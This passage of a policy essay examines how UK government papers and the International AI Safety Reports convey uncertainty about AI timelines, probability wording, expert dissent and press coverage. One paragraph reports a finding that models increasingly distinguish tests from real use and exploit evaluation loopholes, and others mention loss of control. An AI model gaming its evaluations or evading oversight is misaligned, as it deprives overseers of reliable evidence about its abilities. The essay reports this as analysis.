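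There is no basis for treating the five scenarios as equally likely, though their similar length may well lead readers to do so. GO-Science gave two of the five scenarios the top capability score of 5 in 2023, but only one in 2026. With equal weights, this would mean that the chance of the most advanced AI had fallen from 40% to 20%. The number fell because GO-Science had merged two scenarios that overlapped and made the top score harder to reach.

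The five scenarios don't cover every possible future. Each specifies an outcome for six uncertainties. If every uncertainty had two equally likely outcomes, independent of the others, each scenario would have a 1 in 64 chance, and the five together would have about an 8% chance. The outcomes depend on one another, so the real figure is probably higher, but it could still be far below 100%. GO-Science acknowledged that the real future would mix elements of several scenarios.

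GO-Science defended its approach by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes. It argued that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve deep uncertainty, but that scenarios can expose blind spots and challenge officials' assumptions. GO-Science also wanted officials to prepare for futures they would otherwise ignore, and officials who are told that one future has a 60% chance may plan for that one and neglect the rest.

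The practical argument is good, but GO-Science overstated the case against using data to judge how likely each scenario is. It rewrote its scenarios because three years of evidence had made some of the old ones untenable. It also tells departments to decide what to measure to find out which future they are heading towards, which would be pointless if data could not show that one scenario had become more likely than another.

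It would be easier to estimate probabilities for the three capability trajectories than for five detailed stories. Forecasters can at least attempt this, as they did for a sharp acceleration in progress in the 2026 report's pilot study. The gap between the specialists' and superforecasters' estimates supports GO-Science's point about uncertainty, but those estimates are still more useful to an official than none.

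Departments can still judge likelihood for themselves when scenarios omit probabilities. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 scenarios, it assumed advanced AI and dropped the two slow ones.

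## Reporting expert disagreement without a single date

A department that must judge for itself how likely each future is will probably start with the summaries of the official reports. Each summary has a sentence or two on how fast AI will advance. The wording changed with every edition, and only the May 2024 version indicated which speed some experts favoured.

### The wording in each summary

| Document | Wording on future progress | Period | Weights |
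|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science paper, October 2023 | Models will "likely" become more capable; debate on "whether or when" AGI might arrive | Short term for the improvement, none for AGI | "Likely" for the improvement, none for AGI |
| Interim report, May 2024 | Experts variously support slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress | Includes the near future | Some experts think a slowdown "by far most likely"; others think extremely rapid progress "possible or likely" |
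| 2025 report, January 2025 | Anything from slow to extremely rapid | Coming months and years | None |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically | To 2030 | None, though current trends are "consistent with continued improvement" |

The UK government's GO-Science paper described a debate about "whether or when" a single event would happen, a phrase compatible with any probability from zero to 100%. Bengio's team instead described disagreement about the speed of progress, which they could do without defining AGI. But they did not say in any of their summaries how much improvement, over what period, would count as slow or extremely rapid.

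The summary of the UK government's interim report has the most information about what experts believed, but the two groups of experts it describes don't necessarily disagree. Someone could give a slowdown an 85% chance and still think extremely rapid progress is possible, with, say, a 5% chance. Only the experts who thought extremely rapid progress was likely contradict those who expected a slowdown, and readers can't tell how many there were because the summary uses the phrase "possible or likely".

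Bengio's team left this comparison out of the key findings of the *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. They wrote in the capabilities chapter that "both expert opinions and available evidence support each of these trajectories".

That claim is weaker than it sounds. Progress over a given period can't be both slow and extremely rapid, so the probabilities of the three speeds add up to 100%, and evidence that makes one speed more likely must make at least one of the others less likely. Bengio's team may have meant that some findings point to faster progress and others to slower progress, or that the evidence rules out none of the speeds. Both are reasonable claims, but a policymaker would still want to know which speed the evidence favours overall.

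Bengio's team wrote in the chapter that recent progress had often exceeded experts' expectations on widely used tests, and that developers could probably keep increasing training compute at the current rate until about 2030. They thought it "more likely" that this pace would become infeasible after the 2020s. The team therefore judged which outcomes were more likely for compute, but not for what AI would be able to do with it.

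The key findings come closest to giving a timeline when they discuss risks. Some experts thought risks such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled attacks and loss of control were decades away. Others thought AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years.

The wording in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is easier to check because it has an end date and compares future progress with the current rate. The report also gives possible causes of a slowdown, such as shortages of data or energy, and of an acceleration, such as AI that speeds up AI research. According to the introduction, most experts expected AI to continue to improve. Forecasters' probabilities for a sharp acceleration appear in the body of the report but not in the executive summary.

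### The probability yardstick

GO-Science printed a probability yardstick at the end of its paper. UK intelligence analysts use this table to give words such as "likely" a fixed meaning. The table below lists the yardstick's seven terms, with examples of how GO-Science used them.

| Term | Probability | Example in the GO-Science paper |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0 to 5% | None |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% | An existential threat from AI, in the view of many experts |
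| Unlikely | 25 to 35% | Start-ups without competitive funding get as much compute as established companies |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to 50% | None |
| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% | Frontier models become more capable in the short term |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% | A few companies develop the frontier models of the near future |
| Almost certain | 95 to 100% | Frontier models become more capable over the next few years |

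An analyst who estimates a 78% chance has to choose between "likely" and "highly likely", because 78% falls in a gap between the bands. These gaps suggest that nobody should treat the judgements as accurate to a few percentage points.

GO-Science did not say which of its sentences followed the yardstick, and some would be odd if they did. In paragraph 22, it said frontier models were "almost certain" to improve over the next few years if developers still had the necessary resources. In the executive summary, it dropped that condition and called short-term improvement only "likely". On the yardstick, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "likely" means 55% to 75%.

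The summary also describes many experts as considering an existential threat "highly unlikely". GO-Science defined existential risk as the risk of human extinction or societal collapse, so on the yardstick this would mean a 10 to 20% chance of one or the other. These experts probably meant something much lower, since GO-Science described their view in paragraph 87 as "very low likelihood", which is not a term on the yardstick.

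GO-Science did not use the yardstick's terms to say how likely AGI was. It wrote that AGI was "not inevitable", which rules out only a probability of 100%, and that several people at frontier laboratories considered it "a possibility" within ten years. The yardstick defines a "realistic possibility" as 40 to 50% but gives no range for "a possibility".

The yardstick could have described the chance of AGI by a particular year, but its terms might have misled people, and a number would have been more useful. DSIT's paper cited surveys in which the median researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance by 2035. If the figure was only slightly above 10%, the yardstick's term for it is "highly unlikely". A minister could easily take that as a reason to do nothing, even though such a chance would justify some preparation.

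### Who dissented, and about what

Panel members who still objected to the interim report's text could have their objections printed on a page headed "Differing views". Only one of the 32 members did so.

Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, thought the report's tone was "excessively negative". He worried that readers might think the outlook for humanity was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. He also wanted future editions to cover regulatory ways to reduce the risks, and the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on. He thought the lack of attention to human rights assessments was a significant omission. None of his objections concerned the pace of progress.

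The other 31 did not necessarily agree about pace. Bengio's team wrote that the contributors still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", including some about AI capabilities. A nominee who expected a slowdown and one who expected extremely rapid progress could each accept a summary that included both views.

The rules required the writers to explain who disagreed and why. They explained why in their discussion of scaling, but the summary identified the two sides only as "some experts" and "other experts". The writers could have asked the report's 75 contributors which speed of AI progress they thought most likely and printed the totals. The contributors were not a representative sample of AI researchers, but policymakers would have learned whether they were evenly split or had only a few dissenters.

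In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that the report had left out important issues or covered them only briefly because of the short schedule. To avoid conflicts of interest, he had excluded companies from contributing, but he now invited them and civil society groups to submit evidence. He wanted the next report to say more about the environment and unequal global access to AI. He also wanted the writers to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular pieces of research were.

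Bengio did not list the pace of progress among the topics to expand, although the discussion of that topic would have benefited from more explicit judgements about the evidence. The next edition's summary included less on experts' views about pace than the interim report did.

The 2025 and 2026 reports have no page of differing views. The United States had a nominee on the panel for the first two editions but is missing from the list for 2026. Bengio said the United States had commented on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one. It is unclear whether the United States disliked the content or was withdrawing from international agreements more generally.

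### Reasons to leave out a date

Experts disagreed so much that any single date would have hidden what they thought. Suppose half of a panel expects AGI in 2030 and the other half expects it in 2070. Their average is 2050, which nobody on the panel chose. A minister who saw that date in a summary might assume the experts agreed.

A date also depends on the definition of AGI and the wording of the question, as the 77-year gap in the 2016 AI Impacts survey showed. If a summary gave one year without its definition of AGI, readers could apply that year to whatever they understood by the term.

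GO-Science was also worried about false precision, and warned in paragraph 20 that quantitative forecasts depend on assumptions, may draw on too narrow a group of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. It added that they are stronger when combined with qualitative insight. These are good reasons for a report to explain the numerical forecasts it cites, but they don't justify omitting them.

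GO-Science's most distinctive argument, in paragraph 36, was that a model can be dangerous without being AGI. For example, a bank would have to defend itself against a model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks, even if that model cannot plan a holiday and so is not AGI. A government that waited for AGI before acting would therefore act too late.

This is a good argument against making AGI the milestone, but officials still need to know when the dangerous abilities will arrive. GO-Science accepted that risky abilities could outpace efforts to control them if they developed quickly (paragraph 38), and that the success of safety measures would depend partly on the pace of change (paragraph 58), so timing matters even by GO-Science's own account of risk. It could have asked its experts, for instance, when AI would be able to break into a well-defended network. It reported that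 they had no consensus on when specific abilities might emerge, though they agreed to some extent on which would be the most dangerous (paragraph 92).

### Problems with the range

A range from slow to extremely rapid progress is almost impossible to disprove, because any improvement in AI would fall within it. The 2026 wording also allows for a plateau, so only a decline in AI's abilities would clearly contradict it.

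Bengio's team attached no probabilities to the ranges in the summaries, which makes it hard for the team to learn from its record. Researchers judge forecasters by comparing the probabilities they gave with what happened, and nobody can do this for the ranges. If progress turns out to be extremely rapid, for example, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 60% chance will have done better than one who gave it 10%.

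The range, like scenarios without probabilities, does little to help a department choose between a programme for slow progress and one for fast progress.

One practical use of the range is to help governments avoid plans that succeed only if AI stalls or only if it takes off. In the 2025 report, Bengio's team told policymakers they would need to account for all three speeds. The UK government's web page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* also lists evidence-based discussion of uncertainty among the report's aims, so the writers were right to give uncertainty a prominent place.

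Still, most of the reasons for leaving out a date apply to a single year. They are much weaker reasons for leaving out a set of probabilities for when a clearly defined ability will arrive, since the probabilities can show the disagreement and the definition can appear beside them. GO-Science and Bengio's team were right not to put a headline date in their summaries, but they could have given policymakers probabilities of this kind.

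### What climate assessments do differently

The UK government had named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model for the rules of the international reports, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin called the 2025 report the work of the "IPCC of AI". The IPCC has a formal system for reporting uncertainty, which Michael Mastrandrea and colleagues set out in a 2010 guidance note for its authors.

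The system has separate scales for confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Only likelihood is a probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66% and "unlikely" no more than 33%. The UK yardstick defines the same words differently, with "likely" meaning 55 to 75%. An official who reads both climate and AI assessments could easily confuse the two sets of definitions.

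If Bengio's team had used the confidence scale, they would probably have reported low confidence in any forecast of how fast AI would advance, because experts disagreed and had no accepted way to predict it. That would have made it clearer that the evidence was weak, but officials would still not have known which pace was most likely.

Climate scientists can use likelihood terms more easily than AI researchers because they can agree on what to measure. Global average temperature has a definition and a long record, and scientists can test their models against past decades. The underlying physics also stays the same from one report to the next. AI researchers have no comparable measure of general ability and no accepted formula for predicting a model's skills from its training compute, and much of the evidence belongs to companies that do not publish it.

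How much the planet warms depends on future emissions, which depend on what people decide to do. The IPCC therefore also describes several emissions scenarios and estimates the warming under each, without saying how likely the scenarios are. A similar AI assessment might estimate what models could do by 2030 if training compute kept growing at its current rate, and if investment collapsed. Bengio's team came closer to this in the 2026 report, which includes the OECD's four scenarios for AI's abilities by 2030 and capability forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute.

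Some researchers have questioned whether one body could do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued that no single institution could build global scientific agreement on AI's risks. They saw a role for the United Nations, which has broad political legitimacy, alongside a separate report by independent scientists. The work has since divided roughly this way. The UN has its own scientific panel on AI, and Bengio wrote in the 2026 report that his team had narrowed its scope partly to complement that panel.

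### How readers understand uncertainty

Even a carefully defined probability word can mislead readers. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por asked 223 volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. The volunteers' answers differed considerably from the IPCC's definitions, even when they could look those definitions up.

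Budescu and other colleagues repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014). People generally read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

If people read AI reports in the same way, many readers of the GO-Science paper will have taken "almost certain" to mean well below 95%. Printing the yardstick at the end probably did little to prevent this, and GO-Science would have done better to put the percentages in the sentences.

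In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust. They ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Most of the fall came from expressing the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range.

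These results suggest that Bengio's team could have published ranges of probabilities without losing much trust. But van der Bles and colleagues studied uncertainty about existing facts, such as unemployment figures, and readers may react differently to forecasts. Neither research group tested AI reports, and officials who regularly work with risk assessments may read such reports differently from members of the public.

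### Options between a date and a range

The writers could have given a probability for each speed if they had defined the speeds first. The pilot study in the 2026 report did this for one outcome, six years' worth of progress in two years. A plateau could have a similar definition, such as less progress in the next four years than in the past year. Publishing each group's estimates separately would keep their disagreement visible.

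A report can also give several dates for one milestone, each with its own probability. GO-Science and DSIT could have done this with their surveys, which together showed that the typical machine-learning researcher gave human-level AI a more than 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by around 2060. Giving both dates makes it clear that the technology might come soon but that most of the researchers did not expect it to.

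Conditional statements help when experts disagree about only one part of a forecast. For example, two researchers may agree that models would reach a given ability with 100 times more compute, but disagree about whether anyone will pay for it. A conditional forecast separates the technical question from the financial one. Planners still have to estimate how likely the condition is, but economists may be better able to help with that than computer scientists.

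Governments can also decide in advance which test results they would act on. GO-Science suggested in paragraph 37 that measuring the abilities on its list could give warning of worrying developments. This approach can work without a predicted date, provided the government responds quickly enough once the warning comes.

Suppose a government decides to start work on a law when AI can complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and the law takes two years to pass. METR's two estimates of the doubling time for task length were 196 days and 89 days. At the slower rate, models could complete 13-hour tasks by the time the law passed. At the faster rate, they could complete tasks of almost 300 hours, or nearly two months of full-time work. The government would need to choose a much earlier warning sign if it expected the faster rate, so it would still have to forecast.

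In the 2026 report, Bengio's team wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Testing could therefore fail to reveal dangerous abilities before a model's release.

### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls the problem of acting without a settled timeline the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait, a risk may arrive before society is ready, and it may then be too late to respond.

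The team gave the example of cheating in education, which went from negligible to widespread within a year once students had general-purpose AI. A school that waited for solid research on the problem would have responded only after it was widespread.

The dilemma is much less serious if progress is slow, because researchers have time to study each risk as it develops. Waiting then does little harm, whereas it could do great harm if progress is extremely rapid. To judge how serious the dilemma is, a government therefore needs some idea of how likely each speed is, but the summary leaves this out.

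A government may not need to know precisely when a risk will appear. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would prevent £200 million of damage if the risk appeared within three years. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if the chance of the risk appearing in that time is above 5%. Two experts who put the chance at 10% and 80% disagree greatly about timing, but both should support the safeguard. If it cost £100 million, the chance would have to be above 50%, and the government would have to decide which expert to believe. Disagreement about timelines therefore matters most for expensive measures.

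Bengio's team described two ways companies and governments were trying to reduce the dilemma. Some frameworks trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require a developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. When there is no evidence either way, the developer can carry on under the first kind of framework but has to wait under the second. A government that thinks extremely rapid progress is likely has more reason to prefer the second, stricter kind, though it will delay some harmless products.

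The 2026 report puts more emphasis on the drawbacks of acting too early. Bengio's team warned that early measures could be harmful as well as ineffective, and that governments might entrench them. This is a fair addition, since laws can be hard to repeal. But governments can amend a bad law, whereas they may be unable to reverse the damage from a risk they failed to prepare for. Where the damage would be irreversible, they have a reason to act on weaker evidence. The team could not recommend this because its rules required neutrality on policy.

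Some measures are useful however fast AI advances. In the 2025 report, Bengio's team pointed out that companies know far more about their systems than governments or outside researchers do, especially before release. Requiring developers to share more would help officials judge how fast AI was advancing. GO-Science had listed a similar measure in 2023, the reporting of large training runs. It also argued that reducing the harms AI already causes, such as fraud and biased decisions, would be good preparation for "some" future risks. This would not cover risks with no present-day equivalent, and governments would still have to decide how much to spend on those before knowing when they will arrive.

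## How governments, parliaments and the press used the reports

Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, launched the GO-Science paper in a speech at the Royal Society in London on 26 October 2023, the day after it went online. He presented it alongside DSIT's discussion paper and a third report, which drew on intelligence assessments and covered the risks of generative AI up to 2025.

### The launch in October 2023

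Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, called the reports "a stark warning" but gave no date for AGI or for any of the dangers he described. He said that humanity could lose control of a superintelligent AI only in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also told people not to lose sleep over it "right now". This fairly summarised what GO-Science had written about existential risk, but "right now" was his only hint about timing, and it could mean that the danger was five or fifty years away.

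Given the uncertainty, Sunak decided not to rush to regulate, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not fully understand. But he also decided to set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models, because the consequences would be very serious if the risks turned out to be real. These decisions are compatible, since a government can close an institute more easily than it can undo the effects of a bad law, and the institute's tests might provide the evidence needed to write a good one.

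The UK Government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, was less careful about the pace of AI progress. It mentioned "a range of views" about the risks, but said frontier AI was expected to keep evolving "at rapid speed" in the coming years. It left out GO-Science's finding that some experts thought progress would slow down without major advances in design and hardware.

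Some newspapers made the danger sound closer than Sunak had. The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, reported his warning that AI "could soon become 'superintelligent'", although he had not said "soon". It included his reassurance about losing sleep, but also the intelligence assessment that AI could sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats within two years. That forecast was about people misusing AI, but readers who saw it alongside "soon" could easily have applied it to superintelligence.

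HuffPost UK ran the headline *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak*, which left out how unlikely he thought this was, though the article included his reassurance. The trade publication Computer Weekly quoted the whole passage, including the mention of experts who thought it would never happen.

### How scientists reacted

The Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, asked for responses to the speech and the papers. Its heading attributed the DSIT discussion paper to GO-Science, so the two documents were already being confused on the day of the launch. More than a dozen experts from universities and companies commented in its *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, and none mentioned either paper's dates for AGI. They mostly discussed what the government should do.

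Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, thought it would be premature to regulate on the basis of existential threats, especially as researchers, himself included, disagreed so much about them. DSIT had cited his research, which attributes the apparently emergent abilities of language models to their memory, their skill with language and their ability to copy examples in a prompt. He concluded from this that larger models were unlikely to start reasoning.

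Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham wanted safeguards in place "well before we approach certainty that superintelligence is around the corner". Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds thought existential risks were "certainly not imminent", but wanted governments to start negotiating rules straight away because international agreements are hard to reach.

Cohn's argument is the most useful of the three for a government that doesn't know when a risk will appear. Cohn compares the time until the risk appears with the time needed to prepare for it. A government that expects a risk in fifteen years should still start now on a treaty that takes ten. Tayyar Madabushi's argument works only if waiting does little harm, because disagreement among experts also means that some of them may be right to expect trouble soon.

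The experts also disagreed about what the government had said. Stuart Armstrong of Aligned AI, a company that works on controlling advanced AI, wrote that the government had made the "bold claim" that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Gopal Ramchurn of the University of Southampton thought the speech and report showed that attention was shifting from existential risks to "more real" ones, such as misinformation during elections. DSIT had covered both subjects and reported that experts disagreed about loss of control, so both could find support in the text.

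In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford professor of electrical engineering, wrote that extrapolation often gives results "no better than random" and doubted that people could gain much by thinking about the long term. His criticism does not hold for every trend. The interim report projected training compute by extrapolation, and the largest published estimates stayed close to that projection until at least mid-2025. His criticism is stronger against forecasts of AGI, which also require an assumption about how much compute is enough.

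### The Lords ask for a judgement

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was already holding an inquiry into large language models, questioned Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, on 28 November 2023. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), McLean described DSIT's paper as a "call to arms" and her own office's paper, which set out what people on each side thought, as "honest brokerage". She was proud of her office's paper and said others had called it one of the most balanced accounts of the problem to come out of government.

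McLean warned the committee not to assume that companies were on one side and universities on the other. This usefully qualifies her office's judgement, in its paper, that financial interests were highly likely to influence what people in industry said. Even if they do, an official cannot tell what someone thinks about AI from where they work.

One member, Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie, accepted that there were risks "on the one hand" and "on the other", then asked, "But where are we going to land?" She also asked whether the UK had warning signs for AI like those it has for pandemics.

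McLean said it did not. She could have described each step from a single case of swine flu to a pandemic, but nobody had an engineer's description of the steps from current AI to a catastrophe. She thought there were so many opinions because there was so little evidence, and she expected the 2024 models to settle some of the argument. Lord Lipsey suggested that the wide disagreement made AI much harder to deal with, and she agreed.

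The models released in 2024 left more uncertainty about the pace of AI progress than she had hoped. Fourteen months after the hearing, Bengio's team still wrote that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid.

### The dates in the Lords report

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. The committee had heard 41 expert witnesses and chosen to look three years ahead, a time limit that GO-Science had not set itself.

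The committee cited GO-Science's paper on how hard progress is to predict. It saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in AI's ability to solve real-world problems, and said that nobody could predict these leaps from improvements in the inputs. On the UK probability yardstick, "realistic possibility" means 40 to 50%, and GO-Science had not made such a definite judgement about any leap of this kind. The committee did not use GO-Science's dates for AGI in its chapter on trends or its discussion of existential risk.

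It did have other evidence about the longer term. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, expected the compute used for new models to increase by up to a millionfold in ten years and to produce "breath-taking capabilities". A millionfold increase in ten years is 4x a year, the same rate that Bengio's team reported the following May. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that language models were only one piece of a superintelligent system, but that he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to supply the rest.

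The committee took its probability of human-level AI by 2035 from DSIT's paper, but it changed "more than 10%" to 10% and described the machine-learning researchers DSIT had cited as "industry respondents". Without "more than", a minimum looks like an exact estimate. The new description of the respondents matters more, because a reader who has heard about the AI industry's financial interests would trust "industry respondents" less than published researchers.

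The committee then gave its own dates for existential risk, which it defined as a global threat to human life. It used terms from the yardstick, and the table shows what those terms would mean if the committee intended the yardstick's definitions.

| Committee's judgement | Probability on the yardstick | Chance that the risk materialises |
|---|---|---|
| A "remote chance" of existential risks materialising | 0 to 5% | 0 to 5%, at any time |
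| "Almost certain" not to occur within three years | 95 to 100% | 0 to 5% by early 2027 |
| "Highly likely" not to materialise within the next decade | 80 to 90% | 10 to 20% by early 2034 |

These judgements are inconsistent, because if the chance of a global catastrophe is at most 5% at any time, it can't be 10 to 20% in the next ten years. The committee probably wanted to sound a little less sure about ten years than about three, so it moved one step down the yardstick without noticing how large a risk this implied. It also called concern about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary, a word that doesn't fit a 10 to 20% chance of a global catastrophe within a decade.

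A much lower figure is easier to defend. If AI could threaten humanity's existence only after reaching human level, and the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is a little over 10%, then the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2035 must be lower than that. If the committee had shown this calculation, readers could have questioned the survey or the assumption.

The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, went further in public, warning the government not to miss out on an "AI goldrush" through caution about "far-off and improbable risks", in a statement quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon. The evidence in her committee's report gives some support to "improbable" but less to "far-off", since Russell had declined to rule out superintelligence within 20 years and the survey gave a real chance of human-level AI within eleven.

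The committee distinguished existential risks from catastrophic ones, which might kill more than 1,000 people in the UK and cost tens of billions of pounds. It thought a catastrophe was not likely within three years but could not rule one out. Because of this uncertainty, it recommended two measures that a government can use without first agreeing on a date. It asked the AI Safety Institute to publish a set of warning indicators as an immediate priority, quoting McLean on the lack of warning signs and calling this an "intelligence blind spot". It also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models.

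### The scenarios in Whitehall

McLean also told the Lords that on the previous Friday a group of permanent secretaries, the civil servants who run government departments, had tried out her office's five scenarios for 2030 for the first time. They worked in three groups and discussed how their departments would cope in each scenario.

Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked which scenario had been the most challenging. McLean thought it was probably the AI "Wild West", in which there are too many small providers for a government to deal with individually. One participant was confident that the market would sort everything out, while another said they would have to design AI to regulate AI. McLean's own least favourite was the scenario in which AI disappoints and people return to spreadsheets and Google.

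This seems to have worked as a way of finding out what officials assume, since two people who had read the same story expected the government to have very different amounts of work to do. But officials could not use it to decide which story to prepare for. McLean described the scenarios as guides for "thoughtful but busy people" and hoped that departments across Whitehall would use them over the following year.

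In June 2026, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote that its 2023 scenarios had been "used widely across government" and were "in regular demand". It said departments had used them to test policies and explore AI's effects. GO-Science was describing its own product in a document that encourages departments to use the next version. The document's foreword, summary and introduction do not name a department that used the old scenarios or a policy that changed as a result. The claim is plausible, given the meeting of permanent secretaries and the health department's later work with the 2026 set, but nobody outside GO-Science appears to have checked it.

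Outside government, Tom Whittaker of Burges Salmon summarised GO-Science's full scenarios in *Policymaking for Frontier AI in 2030*. He began with the "significant uncertainty" that had led GO-Science to write them.

### The interim report and the Seoul summit

The UK government promoted the interim report in May 2024 differently from the GO-Science paper. Its *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* highlighted the "lack of universal agreement" among experts about what AI could do and how it might develop. It added that progress had been rapid and that experts were unsure whether this pace could last.

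They added that the report was "new research" showing what could happen if governments failed to work together more closely, although it was a review of existing research and made no policy recommendations. They also added that the next 12 months would be important because companies were expected to release more capable models. OpenAI announced o1, one such model, four months later.

Computer Weekly covered the disagreement in *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety*, whose opening sentence repeated the press release's description of it almost word for word. The government had already chosen the disagreement as the news, so the article doesn't show that a journalist read the report and found it striking. The article also left out the press release's sentence about whether the pace could last, so readers learned that experts disagreed about the future of AI but not that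 some expected a slowdown.

techUK, a trade association for British technology companies, looked at the report itself. In techUK's *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, Tess Buckley wrote that some experts thought a slowdown was most likely and others thought extremely rapid progress was possible. The summary had said "possible or likely", so her version left out the experts who actually expected extremely rapid progress.

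Buckley noted that the report made no recommendations, but argued that its discussion of scaling showed the importance of continued investment in computing infrastructure and research on algorithms. Her conclusion is reasonable if more compute keeps making models better. If the slowdown that some experts expected happens because scaling has limits, some of that money would be wasted. techUK's members include companies that would benefit from the investment, so they had a reason to prefer the assumption that more compute would keep improving models.

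Chinasa Okolo, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, had contributed to the interim report's analysis of bias and languages that AI systems serve badly. In *Examining the capabilities and risks of advanced AI systems*, Okolo (2024) repeated that experts expected slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress, but she did not choose between them. She spent much more of the article on biased decisions and the gap between countries that build AI and those that do not. These problems already existed, so she had less need of a forecast than most readers.

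At the summit in Seoul, governments signed a declaration on safe AI and companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies agreed to define the level of risk at which a model would be too dangerous and to explain what they would do if a model approached that level. Such a threshold depends on what a model can do, so a company can set one without predicting when a model will reach it. This suited a summit whose scientific report gave no date for this, but the idea did not come from the report, as Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies of this kind in 2023.

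It is also unclear how well the voluntary commitments have worked. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) reported that Bengio's team found little evidence about how far companies were meeting them.

### The 2025 report and the Paris summit

Bengio's late note about OpenAI's o3 prompted the most dramatic coverage of the 2025 report. In *UK's International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, an article for the technology news site TechRepublic, Jackson (2025) wrote that policymakers might soon have to decide whether to act before they had much evidence. Further down, she reported that experts disagreed about whether problems such as large-scale job losses and loss of control were years or decades away.

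Jackson made two errors about o3, and both overstated the evidence. She wrote that the model had been assessed as part of the report, but Bengio had only described results that OpenAI announced after the report was finished. She also wrote that the results confirmed that more computing power would improve models, but Bengio had said only that it might help overcome earlier limits.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety but did not estimate how fast AI would advance. The United States and the UK refused to sign, though neither country's objection was about timelines. The UK government said the declaration was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with national security. JD Vance, the US vice president,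 warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry.

The Australian government's web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes it as answering three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and what can reduce them. The page did not mention how fast AI is advancing or that experts disagree about the pace, even after officials updated it in June 2026.

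The omission is surprising because Australia's nominee on the expert panel, Bronwyn Fox, had praised the interim report for acknowledging where experts disagreed. The page links to the full report, which includes the missing part. But an Australian official who reads only the summary may not realise that the list of risks could change a great deal within a few years.

Coverage of the 2026 report was more cautious. Computer Weekly began with the finding that the future course of AI was "deeply uncertain", then quoted the whole range for 2030 and the possible causes of a slowdown. It also reported that there was too little evidence to determine when or how AI might become able to escape human control.

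The difference between TechRepublic's and Computer Weekly's coverage may simply reflect different editors, but the reports also opened differently. The 2025 report had a late note about a breakthrough near the front. The 2026 report had no such note there, and its range was easier to find. If journalists mainly use what they see first, writers who want the press to mention uncertainty should put it next to their most exciting result.

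### Keeping 30 governments together

On a favourable reading, governments with very different views of AI could support the reports because the writers recorded disagreement and did not choose a date. Comments from several members of the interim report's expert panel fit this reading. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was glad that the writers had included his main suggestions. Ziv Katzir, who headed Israel's national plan for AI infrastructure, said that predictions were difficult, "especially about the future", and praised the report for mapping both consensus and open debate. Oleksii Molchanovskyi, who chaired Ukraine's expert committee on AI, called the report a solid foundation for strategies.

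The UK government collected these comments for its own press release, so it had no reason to include anyone who was unhappy. Still, Zeng's comment is more informative than ordinary praise because he described how he was treated during the process. He also wrote that the report would not prevent all the risks, which suggests he was speaking for himself.

The United States and the UK both had nominees on the panel for the 2025 report, but less than two weeks after it came out, they refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. A declaration commits a government to a position, whereas a report that makes no recommendations and includes several views commits it to very little. This comparison supports the idea that governments found the report easier to accept, but it can't show how much of this was due to the report giving no date. They might have accepted a report with a range of probabilities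 just as easily, provided it still made no recommendations.

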